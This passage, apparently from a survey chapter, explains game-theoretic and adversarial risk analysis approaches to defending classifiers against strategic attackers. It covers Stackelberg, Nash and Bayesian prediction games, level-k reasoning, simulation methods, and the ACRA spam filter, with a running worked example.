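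Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four archives of real mail, training on 400 old messages at a time and testing on later mail, which they split into 20 periods per archive. They compared filters by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam caught. Their best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 of the 80 periods and significantly worse in 5. On an archive that covered only about three months, most methods did about equally well. The advantage also shrank as the training set grew. Real spammers wrote this mail, which makes the test more demanding than a simulation, but they were reacting to the filters of their day and never saw the ones under test.

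### The example with known costs

In the small example, the defender commits to an option and the attacker sees it, so she can work backwards from his best reply to each option. The table shows this calculation for two values of the cost of tampering with both channels. Tampering with the image alone costs 3 in both cases.

| Defender's choice | Best reply if both channels cost 15 | Her loss | Best reply if both channels cost 13 | Her loss |
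|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier alone | Attack image (gains 15) | 20 | Attack image (gains 15) | 20 |
| Fused image and radar | No attack | 4 | Attack both (gains 1) | 18 |
| Wait for human confirmation | No attack | 9 | No attack | 9 |

If the cost is 15 and she knows it, she can choose fusion and lose 4, because the attacker would not gain from attacking it. That is less than half of what the minimax defender loses by waiting on a day without an attack. But if she believes the cost is 15 when it is 13, he attacks both channels and she loses 18. Had she known the true cost, she would have waited and lost 9.

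The recommendation changes at a cost of 14, where the attacker is indifferent between attacking fusion and leaving it alone. Fusion's loss at that point depends on how ties are resolved. It is 18 under Brückner and Scheffer's pessimistic convention and 4 under the "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes as resolving ties in the leader's favour. An attacker whose cost is 13 gains only 1 by attacking, but the attack raises the defender's loss by 14. A small extra incentive for him, such as a little more publicity, can therefore cause her a large loss.

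### Adversarial training as the zero-sum case

Brückner and Scheffer make the game zero-sum by setting the attacker's loss to the negative of the defender's. His best reply is then the change that raises her loss most, after subtracting the cost of making it. They show that a limit on how far he may move each data point can replace that cost. The defender then minimises her worst-case loss over the permitted changes, which is adversarial training with an added penalty on large weights. Rios Insua and colleagues likewise describe adversarial training as a bilevel problem. Minimax is thus an equilibrium prediction about an attacker who wants only to hurt the defender and incurs no cost for any change within the limit. In the small example, setting both of his costs to zero makes him attack both channels whatever she does, and her equilibrium choice becomes waiting.

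A spammer, however, wants his mail delivered and gains nothing if the filter blocks a legitimate message. In the archive tests, Brückner and Scheffer's worst-case filter beat ordinary logistic regression in 29 periods and never lost to it, so some pessimism helped. But it lost to their best Stackelberg filter in 48 periods and won in only 9, which suggests a more plausible account of the sender's aims helped further.

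### Moving at the same time

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) looks for a Nash equilibrium in the case where neither side can see the other's choice before acting.

The small example has no equilibrium in which each side sticks to one action, because of the cycle described above, but it has one in which both randomise. The attacker tampers with the image one time in eight, which gives the defender the same expected loss from the classifier alone as from fusion (2 + 18/8 = 4 + 2/8 = 4.25). She uses the classifier alone one time in sixteen, which makes his expected gain from the image attack zero. Her expected loss of 4.25 is higher than the 4 she would lose by openly committing to fusion, so she benefits from letting him see her choice. If he could learn only her odds and not which option she was using on the day, she could lower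 her expected loss to about 3.9 by using the classifier alone just under one time in sixteen, which would keep every attack unprofitable.

Some games have several Nash equilibria, and if each side plays its part in a different one, both may do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium. Their proof replaced an earlier one in which Kanzow had found a flaw. It requires the two sides' loss functions to have the same curvature and the defender to penalise large weights strongly enough, along with some technical conditions. When all messages count equally, the defender's penalty coefficient multiplied by ρ, the coefficient that penalises the attacker's changes to messages, must be at least 1. If ρ is 8, the defender's coefficient must be at least 0.125, and if ρ falls to 0.5, it must be at least 2.

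Preparing for an attacker who stays away lowers performance here as well. On mail from a commercial provider, ordinary logistic regression had an F-measure of 0.957 without an attack and 0.912 when a simulated sender played his equilibrium strategy. The Nash version scored 0.924 without the attack and 0.925 with it, so its average score is higher only if such attacks occur more than about 72 percent of the time. On a set of mailing-list messages, the ordinary version scored 0.987 without the attack and 0.958 with it, while the Nash version scored 0.984 and 0.976, which puts the threshold at about 14 percent.

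### Attackers of several types

The defender may be unsure what the attacker wants. In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi showed how to include this uncertainty in a game. Each player has a type, known only to him, that determines his aims. The players share a common prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible types.

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, applied this to regression, where a model predicts a number. The attacker alters the data to pull predictions towards his own targets, and the defender has only a prior over his goals. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, describe the attacker's type as a set of weights for how much he cares about each record.

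Suppose a record has the value 1, the model's prediction equals the recorded value, and the attacker wants a prediction of 3. If c is his weight on this record, he chooses the altered value x′ to minimise

c(x′ − 3)² + (x′ − 1)²,

where the second term is his cost of changing the data. The solution is x′ = (1 + 3c)/(1 + c), so he reports 2 if c is 1 and 2.5 if c is 3. A defender who thinks the two types equally likely fits her model to 2 with probability one half and to 2.5 with probability one half. Her fitted model then changes what each type would report. In a Bayesian equilibrium, her model minimises her expected cost given what every type does, and each type's alteration minimises his own cost given her model. If the prior puts all its probability on one type, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

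Großhans and colleagues found conditions for a unique equilibrium, but only for squared-error costs like the ones above. Guo and colleagues extended the result to a wider class of smooth, convex costs and gave algorithms that provably converge.

Using types also makes the small example less sensitive to a two-unit error in the defender's estimate of the attacker's cost. Suppose tampering with both channels costs the attacker 13 with probability p and 15 with probability 1 − p. Fusion then has an expected loss of 4 + 14p. Waiting has a loss of 9 against either type, because neither attacks a defender who waits. The defender should therefore choose fusion if p is below 5/14, or about 36 percent.

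### The common-knowledge objection

Critics object that these games still assume too much. Rios Insua and colleagues find the common-knowledge assumption throughout the literature that followed Dalvi and colleagues, and *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* calls it untenable in security settings. The objection covers several assumptions, and the games do not all make the same ones.

One premise is that the attacker knows the defence. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer knows every parameter of the original filter. Lowd and Meek call this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, and study how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to evade it. Brückner and colleagues defend the assumption in Stackelberg games that the attacker sees the whole defence. They call it a pessimistic approximation, since email providers and card companies do not publish their security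 measures in full. But the attacker's ignorance does not always help the defender. With fusion, she loses only 4 in the example because the attacker sees it and stays away. If he wrongly believes that she relies on the classifier alone, he attacks the image and she loses 6.

The defender must also know the attacker's costs, an assumption that is harder to justify. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the attacker's cost coefficient, ρ, from the most recent training mail. The coefficient made almost no difference to performance on that mail, though it mattered more on later mail. They concluded that it is difficult to estimate without labelled data from after the change or separate knowledge of the sender. Yet the forecast depends heavily on ρ. In Brückner and Scheffer's simulations, the predicted sender added about 15 words to each spam message and deleted about 18 when ρ was 4, but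 added and deleted fewer than one when ρ was 1,024.

Dalvi and colleagues concede that neither side will know the other's parameters, but think that each can usually make a rough guess. A rough guess is enough when the answer is far from a threshold. For example, if tampering with both channels cost about 30, an error of two units would change nothing. A prior over types makes the guess explicit and lets the defender weigh the consequences of being wrong. She must still decide where the probabilities should come from, and the prior covers only attacks that she has thought of.

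When both players move simultaneously in a Bayesian game, the attacker must also know the defender's prior, because he has to work out her model from it. Harsanyi's existence result assumes that he does. If the defender commits to her model first, the attacker can see it and doesn't need to know her prior, and she needs only her own probabilities for his type. This is the strongest reply to the objection, and it brings the game close to adversarial risk analysis. The two sometimes coincide.

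None of these changes removes the assumption that the attacker is rational, meaning that he finds the best way to pursue his own aims. Even in the simple spam game, finding the cheapest disguise is NP-hard, although Dalvi and colleagues give a fast approximation. They regard optimal play by the opponent as highly unrealistic, and say that standard game theory gives no guidance when the opponent plays otherwise. Brückner and Scheffer warn that if the defender plays a Nash equilibrium and the attacker does not, both may do arbitrarily badly. Types can represent unusual aims, such as revenge, but they do not represent mistakes unless the analyst adds a model of how the attacker errs. Researchers have tried to find out how often attackers make such mistakes by running experiments with people playing the attacker in security games.

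### What recent games assume

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses the Stackelberg form, and relaxes the knowledge assumptions one at a time. In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026), the learner commits to a linear predictor, and a data provider then alters each record to move its prediction towards a target while keeping the record close to the original. The paper improves the computation, but the learner still has to know or guess the provider's targets because they are part of the problem she solves.

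*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) gives the attacker better information than the defender. In its illustration, a ranger predicts where elephants will be and commits to a patrol plan. Poachers then respond knowing both the plan and the elephants' true locations. If ŝ is the predicted state, s the true one and α(ŝ) the plan, her realised value is

U(α(ŝ), reply to α(ŝ) in state s, s).

A prediction that is accurate on average can still produce a plan that poachers exploit, so the paper judges predictions by this value. To compute the plan, the ranger needs to know what the poachers would gain in each state.

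In two other papers, the leader learns about her opponents. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) has her estimate the probability of each follower type, and bounds the error in her estimated best value by a multiple of the error in those probabilities. In *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025), leaders fit models of the other players' reactions during a training phase before the game begins, using those players' best responses with random noise added. A supplier or customer might reveal such responses through normal business, but an attacker has reason to withhold them or to respond misleadingly while the defender is still learning.

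## Putting probabilities on the attacker with adversarial risk analysis

A defender who cannot observe an attacker's costs usually knows something about them. She may know what equipment an attack requires, or what someone paid for a similar one. Adversarial risk analysis lets her express this partial knowledge as probability distributions and use them to work out how likely the attacker is to choose each attack.

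### Origins

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, asked what happens to game theory if a probability is a person's degree of belief. They concluded that some of its standard distinctions, such as the one between two-player and many-player games, lose their importance. The difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more, presumably because repeated play gives each side evidence about the other.

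John Harsanyi, who developed the games with types described in the previous section, objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. Equilibrium and similar concepts describe how rational people play when they expect each other to be rational. He argued that rejecting these concepts discards the information that the players are rational. He also thought the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

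The exchange continued in the same journal issue with Kadane and Larkey's *Reply to Professor Harsanyi* (1982) and Harsanyi's *Rejoinder to Professors Kadane and Larkey* (1982). Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, summarises Kadane and Larkey's position. A player should maximise her expected utility given her probabilities for the other players' moves, but no rule of Bayesian rationality determines how she should arrive at those probabilities. Whether the others are rational and what they want are questions of fact, and she should use all the evidence she has about both. Rational players who follow this advice may not reach an equilibrium.

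Both sides have a point. A defender who knows that an attacker plans carefully should use that knowledge, as Harsanyi's comment implies. But she can know this without knowing what he wants, and an equilibrium calculation requires her to know both.

In *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), Howard Raiffa took a similar approach to Kadane and Larkey, advising one party using a realistic description of how the others were likely to behave. Banks and colleagues point out that none of this early work gave the analyst a procedure for finding the probabilities. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks provided one in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). In their method, the defender assumes the attacker pursues his aims as well as he can, which keeps the information Harsanyi wanted to keep, but she treats those aims as unknown quantities.

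*Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents adversarial risk analysis as a remedy for weaknesses in two older methods. Game theory assumes common knowledge, while conventional risk analysis avoids that assumption but cannot represent an opponent's strategic thinking. Analysts have used adversarial risk analysis to choose routes through a network where an opponent lays ambushes, and to advise a ship's owner on the risk of piracy.

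### The method when the attacker moves second

Suppose that the attacker sees the defender's choice d before he acts. As before, u(d, a, s) is her utility when he chooses attack a and the outcome is s, and p(s | d, a) is her probability for that outcome. She then proceeds as follows:

1. She writes down his decision problem. If his utility is v(d, a, s) and his own probability for the outcome is q(s | d, a), his best attack against d is the a that maximises Σ v(d, a, s) · q(s | d, a), summed over outcomes.
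2. She replaces the unknown v and q with random versions, V and Q. A random utility is a probability distribution over the utility functions he might have, and a random probability is a distribution over the beliefs he might hold.
3. She draws one v and one q from these distributions, solves his problem for each d, and records his best attack. She repeats this J times.
4. She reads the attack forecast off the frequencies:

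π(a | d) ≈ (number of draws in which a is his best attack against d) / J.

5. She chooses the d that maximises her expected utility,

Σ u(d, a, s) · p(s | d, a) · π(a | d),

summed over attacks and outcomes.

As J grows, the frequencies approach the exact forecast, which is the probability that a maximises Σ V(d, a, s) · Q(s | d, a).

The attacker's beliefs q can differ from the defender's probabilities p. An attacker who overrates his own skill will attempt attacks that she expects to fail, and a forecast based only on her probabilities would miss them.

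Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is about the outcome once both sides have acted, and p describes it. Epistemic uncertainty is about the attacker's aims, beliefs and resources, which V and Q describe. Concept uncertainty is about how the attacker makes decisions. He may maximise expected utility, look for an equilibrium, or choose at random. The steps above assume that he maximises. A defender who is unsure can make a forecast for each way of deciding and average the forecasts, weighting each by the probability that the attacker decides that way.

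If she thinks that he does not reason about her at all, she can use his record in place of the first four steps. Banks and colleagues give the formula

π(a) = (α(a) + x(a)) / (sum of the same quantity over all attacks),

where x(a) is how often he has chosen a and α(a) expresses her opinion before seeing any data. Suppose each α is 1, and in 48 encounters he did nothing 40 times, tampered with the image 8 times and never tampered with both channels. The forecast is then 41/51 for no attack, 9/51 for the image and 1/51 for both. The α keeps an attack that she has never seen from having probability zero. As long as every attack has some probability, her choice cannot be a dominated one, meaning that no other option does at least as well against every attack and better against at least one. But this forecast does not depend on her choice, so it is open to the game theorists' objection that an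 attacker who adapts will make it wrong.

### The example with an uncertain cost

In the example of the approaching object, suppose the defender thinks the cost of tampering with both channels is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 20. Everything else stays the same, including the cost of 3 for tampering with the image alone.

If she chooses fusion, he never gains from tampering with the image alone. An attack on both channels raises her loss by 14, so he gains from it when it costs him less than 14. Five draws of the cost might be 11.2, 17.5, 13.1, 19.0 and 15.6. Attacking both channels is his best choice in the first and third draws, a frequency of 0.4, which happens to equal the exact probability, (14 − 10)/(20 − 10).

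His reply to her other options is the same in every draw of the uncertain cost. He attacks the image if she relies on the classifier and does nothing if she waits.

| Defender's choice | Attack forecast | Expected loss, cost 10 to 20 | Expected loss, cost 12 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier alone | Image attack, certain | 20 | 20 |
| Fused image and radar | Both channels with probability 0.4 (10 to 20) or 1/3 (12 to 18), otherwise none | 9.6 | 8.67 |
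| Wait for human confirmation | No attack, certain | 9 | 9 |

With the wider range, fusion has an expected loss of 0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 4 = 9.6, so she waits. With the narrower range, the probability of attack falls to (14 − 12)/(18 − 12) = 1/3, fusion's expected loss falls to 8.67, and she chooses fusion. She switches at an attack probability of 5/14, as in the previous section.

Both ranges have a midpoint of 15. Fusion was also the better choice in the equilibrium calculation when the cost was known to be 15, with a loss of only 4. Her best single estimate of the cost is therefore the same in all three cases, and the recommendation depends on how unsure she is about it. She should wait if the range extends more than 3.5 to either side of 15, but she may not be able to know the range that precisely.

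The number of draws also matters when the answer is this close to the switching point. With the wider range and 100 draws, the estimated frequency would fall below 5/14 about 18 percent of the time, and she would choose fusion by mistake. With 1,000 draws, this would happen about 0.3 percent of the time.

She can also use the forecast to value better intelligence. If she could learn the true cost before choosing, she would wait when it was below 14 and use fusion otherwise. With the wider range, her expected loss would be 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6, which is 3 less than she can achieve without knowing, so the information is worth up to 3 units to her.

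Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, found a similar effect in a problem with more options. An organisation worth €7 million chooses among ten levels of protection against a hacker, at costs from €0.05 million to €0.5 million. The chance that an attack succeeds is 50 percent at level 0, 5 percent at level 8 and 1 percent at level 9. The hacker gains about €2 million if he succeeds and loses about €0.5 million if he fails. A single number describes his appetite for risk. If the organisation knows that this number is 1, its best choice is level 8, which is just enough to deter him.

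If the hacker's appetite for risk could be anything from 0 to 2, and his estimate of his chances is also uncertain, the best choice moves to level 9. A rough calculation from the same figures, ignoring the uncertainty about his estimate, shows why. At level 8, a hacker would attack if his appetite for risk were above about 1.15, which covers about 42 percent of the range. At level 9, no hacker in the range would attack, because the chance of success is only 1 percent. Moving from level 8 to level 9 costs only €0.05 million, while a successful attack destroys the whole business.

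Ekin and colleagues also recalculated the equilibrium 10,000 times with slightly different aims and beliefs for the hacker. Level 8 was the best choice in only 25 percent of these runs, and level 9 was best in 42 percent. This result is a reason to distrust an equilibrium calculated from one point estimate of the hacker's aims and beliefs, though it comes from a single invented example.

### The same answer from a Bayesian Stackelberg game

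In the last game of the previous section's small example, the attacker's cost was either 13 or 15. A Bayesian Stackelberg game can also have a continuous range of attacker types, such as one for each cost between 10 and 20, all equally likely. Against fusion, an attacker whose cost is below 14 attacks both channels and one whose cost is above 14 does nothing, so the leader's expected loss is (4 × 18 + 6 × 4)/10 = 9.6. Her expected loss from waiting is still 9, so she waits.

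The agreement is general. For a finite set of types c, the leader in the game calculates

Σ over c of P(c) · L(d, best reply of type c to d).

She can group together all the types that reply to d with the same attack. The sum then becomes

Σ over a of L(d, a) · P(best reply to d is a),

and the probability in the second sum is the attack forecast π(a | d). Banks and colleagues prove the same result for continuous types. They conclude that adversarial risk analysis gives the user of a Bayesian game a way to specify the types and their prior, which the theory of such games takes as given.

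The two methods still interpret the prior differently. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes the common prior in Harsanyi's games as though chance had drawn the players' characteristics from populations in which everyone knows the proportion of each type. In adversarial risk analysis, the prior belongs to the defender alone, and nobody else needs to share or know it. The difference doesn't affect the calculation as long as the attacker can see everything that matters to him before he acts.

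### When the attacker must guess the defence

If neither side sees the other's choice before acting, her forecast π(a) can no longer depend on d. She maximises

Σ u(d, a, s) · p(s | d, a) · π(a).

The attacker's problem gains a new term. Let r(d) be the probability that he gives to her choosing d. He maximises

Σ v(d, a, s) · q(s | d, a) · r(d),

now summed over her options as well as the outcomes. She does not know r any more than she knows v or q, so she replaces it with a random version, R. The forecast π(a) is then the probability that a maximises the sum with V, Q and R in place of v, q and r.

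Of the three, r is the hardest to obtain, because it describes the attacker's opinion of a decision that the defender is still making. If he is intelligent, he forms r by analysing her problem, which includes her forecast of his attack. To model him, she needs a view of what he thinks she expects him to do, which depends on what he thinks she believes about his own expectations, and so on without end.

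Level-k reasoning cuts this regress off at a chosen depth. A level-0 player does not think about the opponent at all, and a level-k player responds optimally to an opponent at level k − 1. In the small example, with the cost again between 10 and 20, the first five levels look like this:

| Player | Expects | Chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Level-0 defender | No attack | Image classifier alone |
| Level-1 attacker | Image classifier alone | Attack the image |
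| Level-2 defender | Image attack | Fusion |
| Level-3 attacker | Fusion | Attack both channels if the cost is below 14, otherwise nothing |
| Level-4 defender | Attack on both channels with probability 0.4, otherwise none | Image classifier alone |

The level-4 defender returns to the classifier because her choice no longer changes the forecast. If the attacker attacks both channels with probability 0.4 whatever she does, her expected losses are 9.2 for the classifier, 9.4 for waiting and 9.6 for fusion. A level-5 attacker would then attack the image again, and the choices repeat from there. Reasoning through more levels does not settle her choice, so she needs another reason to stop at a particular level.

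One reason for the defender to stop at a low level is that people rarely reason beyond level 2 in experiments cited by Banks and colleagues, except in highly structured games such as chess. They also suggest that she stop when she has no information for the next level and use a non-informative distribution there, which favours no option over another. If she supposes that the attacker considers her three options equally likely, the image attack gains him (18 + 2 + 0)/3 − 3, or about 3.7, on average. The attack on both channels gains him at most 1, so she again expects an image attack and chooses fusion.

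She can also spread her probability over several levels. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be a level-1 attacker, who expects the classifier, or a level-3 attacker, who expects fusion. Her forecast is then 0.5 for the image attack, 0.2 for the attack on both channels and 0.3 for no attack. Fusion has the lowest expected loss at 7.8, compared with 9.2 for waiting and 14.6 for the classifier.

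The forecast would be different for a single attacker who is himself unsure between the classifier and fusion. He gains 7 on average from attacking the image and at most 6 from attacking both channels, so he always attacks the image. R therefore has to represent her uncertainty about his belief separately from any uncertainty within that belief.

In this setting, adversarial risk analysis and Bayesian game theory can give different answers. The Bayesian equilibrium of the simultaneous example assumes that the attacker knows the defender's distribution for his cost. In this equilibrium, she uses fusion 89.7 percent of the time, uses the classifier 6.7 percent, and waits 3.6 percent. He attacks both channels if this costs him less than 13.8, and otherwise attacks the image about one time in twenty. Her expected loss is 9.38. A level-2 defender always chooses fusion and expects to lose 6, which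 is right only if he attacks the image. If he correctly expects fusion, her expected loss is 9.6.

*Insider threat modeling* reports that in a basic simultaneous game with n players, adversarial risk analysis requires n − 1 probability distributions and Bayesian game theory requires n(n − 1). With five players, that is 4 distributions instead of 20. But this count treats the forecast of each opponent as one distribution, and each forecast needs several inputs. According to Banks and colleagues, modelling an opponent who thinks about the defender requires his utilities, his probabilities for outcomes, and his beliefs about her choice. Modelling how he forms those beliefs, instead of specifying them directly, adds three more quantities of the same kinds, as does each further level of reasoning. They say that every version of the method takes significant effort.

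### When the defender has private information

The regress also appears when the attacker sees her choice but not the reasons for it. Let h be a fact that only the defender knows, such as whether her radar has a hidden safeguard. Knowing h, she maximises

Σ u(d, a, s) · p(s | d, a, h) · π(a | d).

Her forecast does not depend on h, because he cannot observe it. But he can draw conclusions about h from her choice. He maximises

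Σ v(d, a, s) · q(s | d, a, h) · r(h | d),

summed over outcomes and over the possible values of h, where r(h | d) is his probability for h after seeing d. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to r(d | h) · r(h). The second factor is his opinion about h before he saw anything. The first is his view of what she would do if h were true, so once more she has to model his model of her.

Suppose the safeguard would limit the extra loss from an attack on both channels under fusion to 2, the same as for an image attack. She does not have it, so her extra loss would be 14. Before he sees her choice, he gives the safeguard a probability of one quarter. If he believes that she would use fusion with or without it, that probability does not change when he sees fusion, and his expected gain from the attack is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 14 = 11 minus the cost. With costs between 10 and 20, he attacks with probability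 0.1, and her expected loss from fusion is 5.4. Fusion is then better for her than waiting, because he is unsure whether she has the safeguard.

If he believes that only a defender with the safeguard would risk fusion, he takes her choice of fusion as proof that she has the safeguard and never attacks, so she loses 4. If he is sure that she has no safeguard, the probability of attack returns to 0.4 and she should wait. Her forecast of that probability can therefore range from 0 to 0.4 depending on how he interprets her choice, even if she has his costs right. Level-k reasoning also stops this regress, by fixing how a defender at some low level would choose for each value of h.

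### Computing the forecast

The small example needs no computer. In larger problems the attacker's expected utility often has no simple formula, so the defender estimates it by simulation. This happens inside the simulation that produces the forecast. The usual method, nested Monte Carlo, draws a possible attacker, simulates Q outcomes for each attack against each defence to find his best one, and repeats this for J attackers. It then simulates the defender's own results with P draws for each defence. According to Ekin and colleagues, the number of samples is

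(number of defences) × [J × (number of attacks × Q + 2) + 2P].

With 10 defences, 2 attacks and J, Q and P all equal to 1,000, this comes to about 20 million samples. With 1,000 defences and 1,000 attacks, it comes to about a trillion.

Problems of that size arise easily when each side divides resources among several targets. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (El-Amine, 2021) lets each side allocate its resources in steps of one tenth, which gives each side 11 possible allocations with two targets and 1,001 with five. The calculation also needs more possible attackers and finer averages with more targets, so the number of computations grows from just over 1 million with two targets to more than 4 billion with three and 10 quadrillion with five.

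When there are too many options to compare, analysts have searched only some of them. El-Amine describes a study for a real railway operator worried about pickpockets and fare evaders. The offenders chose only whether to steal, but the operator had too many possible combinations of security measures to compare them all. The analysts started from random combinations and improved each one step by step, which can miss the best combination. El-Amine instead gives more of the simulation budget to the options that are hardest to rank. On a test problem with a known solution, this method found the best option quickly and did better than the railway analysts' search.

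Augmented probability simulation avoids the loops over defences and attacks. It turns the search for the best option into a random walk that spends more time at better options. Given an attack forecast, the walk for the defender's problem works as follows:

1. Start from any defence, and draw an attack from the forecast and an outcome from p.
2. Propose another defence at random, and draw an attack and an outcome for it.
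3. Divide the utility of the new result by the utility of the current one. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the new defence. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. Repeat many times, discard the early steps, and choose the defence that the walk visited most.

In the long run, the walk spends time at each defence in proportion to that defence's expected utility, so it visits the best defence most often. This requires positive utilities, so in the small example she can define utility as 21 minus her loss. With costs between 10 and 20, the expected utilities are 1 for the classifier, 11.4 for fusion and 12 for waiting, and the walk spends about 4, 47 and 49 percent of its time at them.

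In a short walk, random variation could easily hide the difference between 47 and 49 percent. Ekin and colleagues enlarge the difference by drawing H results for each defence and multiplying the H utility ratios. The walk then spends time at each defence in proportion to that defence's expected utility raised to the power H. With H = 20, the walk in the example would spend about 74 percent of its time at waiting and 26 percent at fusion.

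For each possible attacker, a separate walk over attacks finds that attacker's best one, which is used as one draw from the forecast. If the defender's walk has N steps and each attacker's walk has M, the total is N × (2M + 5) + 2M + 4 samples. The formula doesn't include the number of available defences and attacks, but the walks still have to be long enough to explore them.

Ekin and colleagues compared nested simulation with the random walk in a game where each side chooses what share of its resources to spend on defending or attacking a server. Nested simulation took 0.007 seconds to find the best share to within 0.1, and the random walk took 0.24 seconds. When the answer had to be within 0.01, nested simulation took 13.5 seconds and the random walk took 2.5. The random walk is thus worth using only when there are many options or the answer must be precise. The defender in this game knew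 the attacker's aims, so the test did not include the additional draws that a full attack forecast requires.

Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2025), in *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games*, extend the random walk to games in which both sides act at the same time. Their level-2 defender assumes that the attacker maximises expected utility and treats her as a player who does not reason about him. Each walk starts by drawing his utility, his beliefs about outcomes and his beliefs about her choice, and ends with one attack that goes into the forecast.

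Camacho and colleagues also cover conflicts with several rounds. In a game with two rounds, the defender would ordinarily work backwards through six steps. She averages over the second outcome, the second attack, the first outcome and the first attack, then finds the best second defence for each first defence, and then picks the first defence. Camacho and colleagues replace these steps with two random walks. The first walk finds the second-round policy, and the second walk uses that policy to choose the first defence.

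They then generalise to any conflict that an analyst can draw as a two-agent influence diagram, including those with continuous choices. In 1986 Ross Shachter, who developed a standard algorithm for solving influence diagrams, posed solving them with several decision-makers as an open problem. Camacho and colleagues describe their method as the first general solution, although earlier work had solved the version with finitely many options. They illustrate it with a disinformation war.

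For the single-round game, they prove that the walk finds the defender's best option as the number of steps grows. The proof requires positive, continuous utilities, decision sets that are closed and bounded, outcome probabilities that are positive and vary continuously with the choices, and proposals that can reach every option. The guarantee covers only the calculation, so if the walk uses a poor description of the attacker, it will converge on the best response to that description rather than to the real attacker.

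## Adversarial risk analysis applied to classifiers, regression and learned policies

From clean training data alone, a defender can estimate how likely each class is for an untouched input, but not for an input x′ that an attacker may have altered. With an attack forecast, she can work out which original inputs could have become x′ and how likely each one is, and then use this to estimate the class probabilities for x′.

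### Working back to the original message

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, derive a classification rule for an attacker who alters malicious inputs and leaves innocent ones alone. They call the method ACRA. Let + stand for malicious and − for innocent, and let u(c, y) be the defender's utility when she predicts class c and the true class is y. By Bayes' rule, she should choose the c that maximises

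u(c, +) · p(+) · p(x′ | +) + u(c, −) · p(−) · p(x′ | −).

She can estimate p(x′ | −) from clean data, since the attacker does not touch innocent messages. But a malicious x′ may have started as any message x that an attack could turn into x′, so

p(x′ | +) = Σ π(x → x′) · p(x | +).

The sum runs over all possible original messages x, including x′ itself. The forecast π(x → x′) is her probability that an attacker with the malicious message x would send it as x′. She can estimate p(x | +), the frequency of x among malicious messages, from clean data.

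In an example with invented figures, 40 percent of mail is spam, a spammer can insert at most one word, and a filter looks only for the words "prize" and "meeting". A message arrives containing both.

| Possible original | Share of spam | Forecast that he sends it with both words | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" only | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.140 |
| both words | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| "meeting" only | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

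If 3 percent of legitimate mail contains both words, an ordinary filter compares 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for spam with 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 for legitimate mail, and delivers the message. ACRA compares 0.4 × 0.145 = 0.058 with the same 0.018. This raises the probability of spam from 18 to 76 percent, so ACRA flags the message.

The decision would be the same for any forecast above 0.2 in the first row. If false alarms were more serious, with utilities of 1 for a correct decision, −1 for missed spam and −5 for flagging legitimate mail, the filter would flag the message only if the spam side were more than three times as large as the legitimate side, which requires a forecast above 0.65. Under common knowledge every forecast would be 0 or 1, because the defender would know what the spammer does with each message.

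The rule can also hurt a defender who expects too much tampering. Suppose a message arrives with only "prize", which 5 percent of legitimate messages contain. The ordinary filter compares 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 for spam with 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for legitimate mail and flags the message. Under ACRA, the defender expects the spammer to leave such a message unchanged only 30 percent of the time, so the filter compares 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024 with 0.03 and delivers it. A spammer who stopped inserting words would get these messages through.

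### The spam experiment

To obtain the forecast, Naveiro and colleagues draw the spammer's unknown aims and beliefs many times and count how often each alteration is his best choice, as in the general method. His expected utility for an alteration is

P · u(caught) + (1 − P) · u(delivered),

where P is his probability that the filter will flag the altered message. In their experiment he gains about 5 if the spam gets through and loses about 5 if it doesn't, and inserting a word costs him about 0.5. They also assume that he likes risk, which they represent by a utility of exp(ρ × net gain) with ρ around 0.5. With these values, if an unaltered message has a 10 percent chance of delivery, inserting a word is worthwhile once it raises the chance above about 13 percent. The assumed spammer therefore rarely leaves a message alone.

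P is harder to specify, because the attacker's belief about the defender's decision leads to the regress described in the previous section. Naveiro and colleagues stop the regress early by centring the distribution of P on the probability of spam that the defender herself would assign to the altered message. A parameter k controls the spread of the distribution.

The researchers used 4,601 emails from Spambase, a public collection. Of these, 1,813 were spam, and each email was described by the presence or absence of 54 words. In each of 100 repetitions, the researchers trained a naive Bayes filter on three quarters of the mail and simulated attacks on the rest, inserting at most one word per message. The ordinary filter was 76.1 percent accurate under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered mail was about 88 percent, an estimate based on Rios Insua and colleagues' report that it missed 19 percent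 of spam there. ACRA was 91.9 percent accurate under attack. It missed 17.7 percent of spam, compared with 50 percent for the ordinary filter, and flagged 1.9 percent of legitimate mail.

The preprint gives the ordinary filter's false alarm rate as 68.0 percent, which must be a misprint. Spam made up 39 percent of the mail, so a filter that missed half of it and flagged 68 percent of legitimate mail would have classified only 39 percent of messages correctly. A rate of 6.8 percent fits the stated accuracy and is close to the 6.6 percent the preprint gives for the same type of filter in a later test on the same collection.

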